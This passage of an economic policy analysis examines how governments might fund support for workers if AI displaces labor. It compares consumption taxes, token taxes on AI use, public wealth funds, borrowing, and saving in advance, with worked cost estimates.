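Here s is labor's share of income and ε measures how much taxed work shrinks when the tax rises. With ε at 0.5 and labor receiving 60 percent of income, the ceiling on revenue is 46 percent of GDP. If labor's share fell to 20 percent, the ceiling would be 18 percent, about what the federal government now collects from all its taxes. Reaching it would take a tax rate of about 90 percent.

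Everyone who spends pays a consumption tax, including people who live on profits. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on labor income plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. The tax does not discourage investment, because people owe it only when they spend.

Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, which is the usual objection to them. Korinek and Lockwood answer that the government can return part of the revenue as equal payments to everyone, or tax high spending at higher rates. A consumption tax that pushed prices up by 5 percent would also add about $80 billion a year to Social Security's cost, because benefits rise with consumer prices. The revenue would go to the Treasury, so the trust funds would be worse off unless Congress gave them a share.

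The last stage applies only if AI systems run businesses largely by themselves and reinvest the proceeds, so that little of their output becomes human income or spending. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing these systems as a harvesting problem, in which taking too much now leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax is about 4 percent of the AI systems' capital and depends only on how patient people are. Under another common assumption about how people value future consumption, it is about 11 percent.

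For now, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, recommend modernizing consumption taxes, learning to identify and tax monopoly profits, and leaving AI hardware untaxed. They compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.

Other economists would tax AI sooner. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that such a tax becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, and that this could happen soon. Korinek and Lockwood themselves cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's argument that taxing machines that replace workers can steer inventors toward tools that help workers. This argument weakens once labor has lost most of its value.

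Price and Suresh, whose simulations found federal revenue highly exposed to AI, recommend four responses:

- Shift taxes from labor toward companies and particular goods and services, and close loopholes such as moving patents to foreign subsidiaries.
- Use monetary or fiscal policy to support total spending if cheap AI causes prices to fall.
- Plan a universal income or similar program, with secure funding, in case labor income drops sharply.
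- Regulate, specially tax or nationalize AI systems if a few firms make windfall profits.

A corporate tax would raise little if AI were sold at cost, because there would be little profit to tax. A consumption tax would still work, though falling prices would reduce its revenue in dollars. The case for planning early is stronger than the case for any particular tax rate, because new taxes take years to set up. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments have sometimes been late in creating new taxes to match a changed economy.

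### Proposals to tax AI

Many 2026 proposals call for a token tax, a charge on the small units of text that AI models process and companies bill for. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, would use a token tax to pay for an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 percent surcharge reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use. Senator Warren argued for a tax on the energy data centers use.

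Amodei's levy would raise little at first. It would need $4.6 trillion of AI revenue, about a seventh of US GDP, to replace the $137 billion a year that Social Security would lose if taxable payroll fell by 10 percent. The 10 percent surcharge would need about $1.4 trillion to raise the same amount. The levy's proceeds would grow with AI revenue, so it would work better as insurance than as a source of money today.

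The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, opposes a special tax on AI. It points out that taxes on particular goods, such as cigarettes and gasoline, bring in small and volatile sums. It also notes that Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an "AI Horizon Fund", paid for by AI companies, doesn't specify the tax. Legislators would also have to define AI, which is becoming part of most software.

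Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes only on sales to consumers, because a tax on business use would discourage productive investment and accumulate at each stage of production. But replacing an accountant or a call-center worker with AI is business use, so their version would exempt the activity that many advocates want to tax. They would reply that the savings eventually reach consumers or shareholders, and a general consumption tax would tax that money when they spend it.

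*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* examines what happens when foreigners own the AI that a country uses. The profits can then be held abroad, where the country's corporate tax can't reach them, but a tax on domestic purchases, such as a token tax, still applies. Token taxes might therefore appeal more to countries that import AI than to the United States.

ITEP (2026), a think tank that favors progressive taxes, sets out three aims that Congress could pursue through the tax code: spreading the gains from AI more widely, charging for specific harms, and acquiring a public stake in AI companies. It does not endorse any single AI tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also looks for taxes suited to particular harms. These aims can conflict, since a tax raises less money if it discourages a harmful use.

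### Public wealth funds

A government can also set up a public wealth fund that buys shares in companies that gain from AI and uses the returns for public purposes. Korinek and Lockwood value such funds mainly as insurance, because their returns would be modest if AI disappointed and large if it transformed the economy, when revenue from wage taxes would be falling.

A useful fund would have to be very large. At a real return of 4 percent, replacing $137 billion a year would take about $3.4 trillion, more than Social Security's reserves at their peak.

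Dynan and colleagues describe ways the government could acquire shares and the problems with them. If it borrowed to buy shares, it would be betting that the shares would earn more than the interest on its debt. It could instead require AI companies to pay a one-time tax in their own shares, as the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed, but it would then have to decide which firms count as AI companies. Much of the gain might also go to early investors before the companies sell shares to the public. A fund could buy into private firms, but it would be harder to run and would have conspicuous failures.

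A government that buys shares now may also pay for gains that never arrive, because prices already reflect investors' hopes for AI. If an AI boom collapsed, its fund could lose value while unemployment rose, as Sweden's buffer fund did in 2008. Owning shares across the whole world economy would reduce the risk of overpaying more than the risk of losses during high unemployment.

Supporters answer that public ownership lasts longer than taxes, because a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving away a public fund would meet more resistance. They also warn that if Congress waits, owners who had grown much richer from AI would have more power to block a fund. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could begin with modest purchases, or set a trigger that starts them when capital's share of income passes a fixed level.

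### Borrowing when the shock comes

The government can borrow without a forecast because it can wait until people lose work. If they don't, it has taken no money from anyone. In 2020, borrowing let Congress support millions of people within weeks, long before any new tax could have raised the money.

Borrowing works best when job losses are temporary. If they are permanent, the debt grows every year until the government finds another source of money. The pension record suggests that lawmakers would put off that decision, as they have whenever Social Security's reserves or a transfer between funds could cover the shortfall. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by pairing the borrowing with a tax that begins later, like the surcharge that repays unemployment loans.

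If AI raised output and destroyed jobs at the same time, the Treasury might also pay higher interest rates than it does today. CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by about the same amount.

### What saving in advance would cost

Suppose 10 million Americans lost their jobs at once, about 6 percent of the labor force and close to the total loss in the severe scenario of Dynan and colleagues. A program pays each of them $30,000 a year, roughly half of average taxable earnings. That comes to $300 billion a year. If it runs for five years and the fund earns 2.3 percent above inflation, the Trustees' long-run assumption for Treasury bonds, the government needs $1.43 trillion on the day the program starts:

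fund needed = 300 × (1 + 1/1.023 + 1/1.023² + 1/1.023³ + 1/1.023⁴) = $1,434 billion

To reach that sum in n years, it must set aside each year:

yearly saving = fund needed × 0.023 ÷ (1.023ⁿ − 1)

| | Shock in 5 years | Shock in 20 years | Shock never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving, five-year program | $274 billion | $57 billion | Same as the plan chosen |
| Share of today's taxable payroll | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% or 0.5% |
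| Fund when saving ends | $1.43 trillion | $1.43 trillion | $1.43 trillion, unspent |

All figures are in today's prices. The date of the shock affects the calculation more than any other factor, and it is the one forecasters know least about. If the government saved for a shock expected in 20 years and it came in five, the fund would hold about $300 billion, enough for the first year, and the government would have to borrow the remaining $1.1 trillion or so. If it saved for a shock expected in five years and it came in 20, the fund would have grown to about $2 trillion, some 40 percent more than needed.

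If the shock never came, the government could use the money to pay down debt or return it to taxpayers. But the people who had paid the tax would have had less to spend for up to 20 years, and some would have died before getting anything back. If Congress had used the surpluses to justify other spending, as Nataraj and Shoven believe it did with Social Security's, there would be little to return.

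Borrowing the same $1.43 trillion and repaying it over 20 years would cost about $90 billion a year. This is more than the $57 billion a year for saving only because the payments come later, and at the same interest rate the two plans cost the same in present value. Saving spreads the cost over people who still have jobs and protects the government against high interest rates in a crisis. Borrowing requires no payments unless the shock arrives, but then taxpayers in a damaged economy have to repay the debt.

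Saving in advance is much harder if the job losses are permanent. Paying $300 billion a year forever would require a fund of about $13.3 trillion. Building that fund over 20 years would take $533 billion a year, more than the program's annual cost. A government could reasonably save for the first year or two, but after that it would need a tax whose revenue held up when wages fell.
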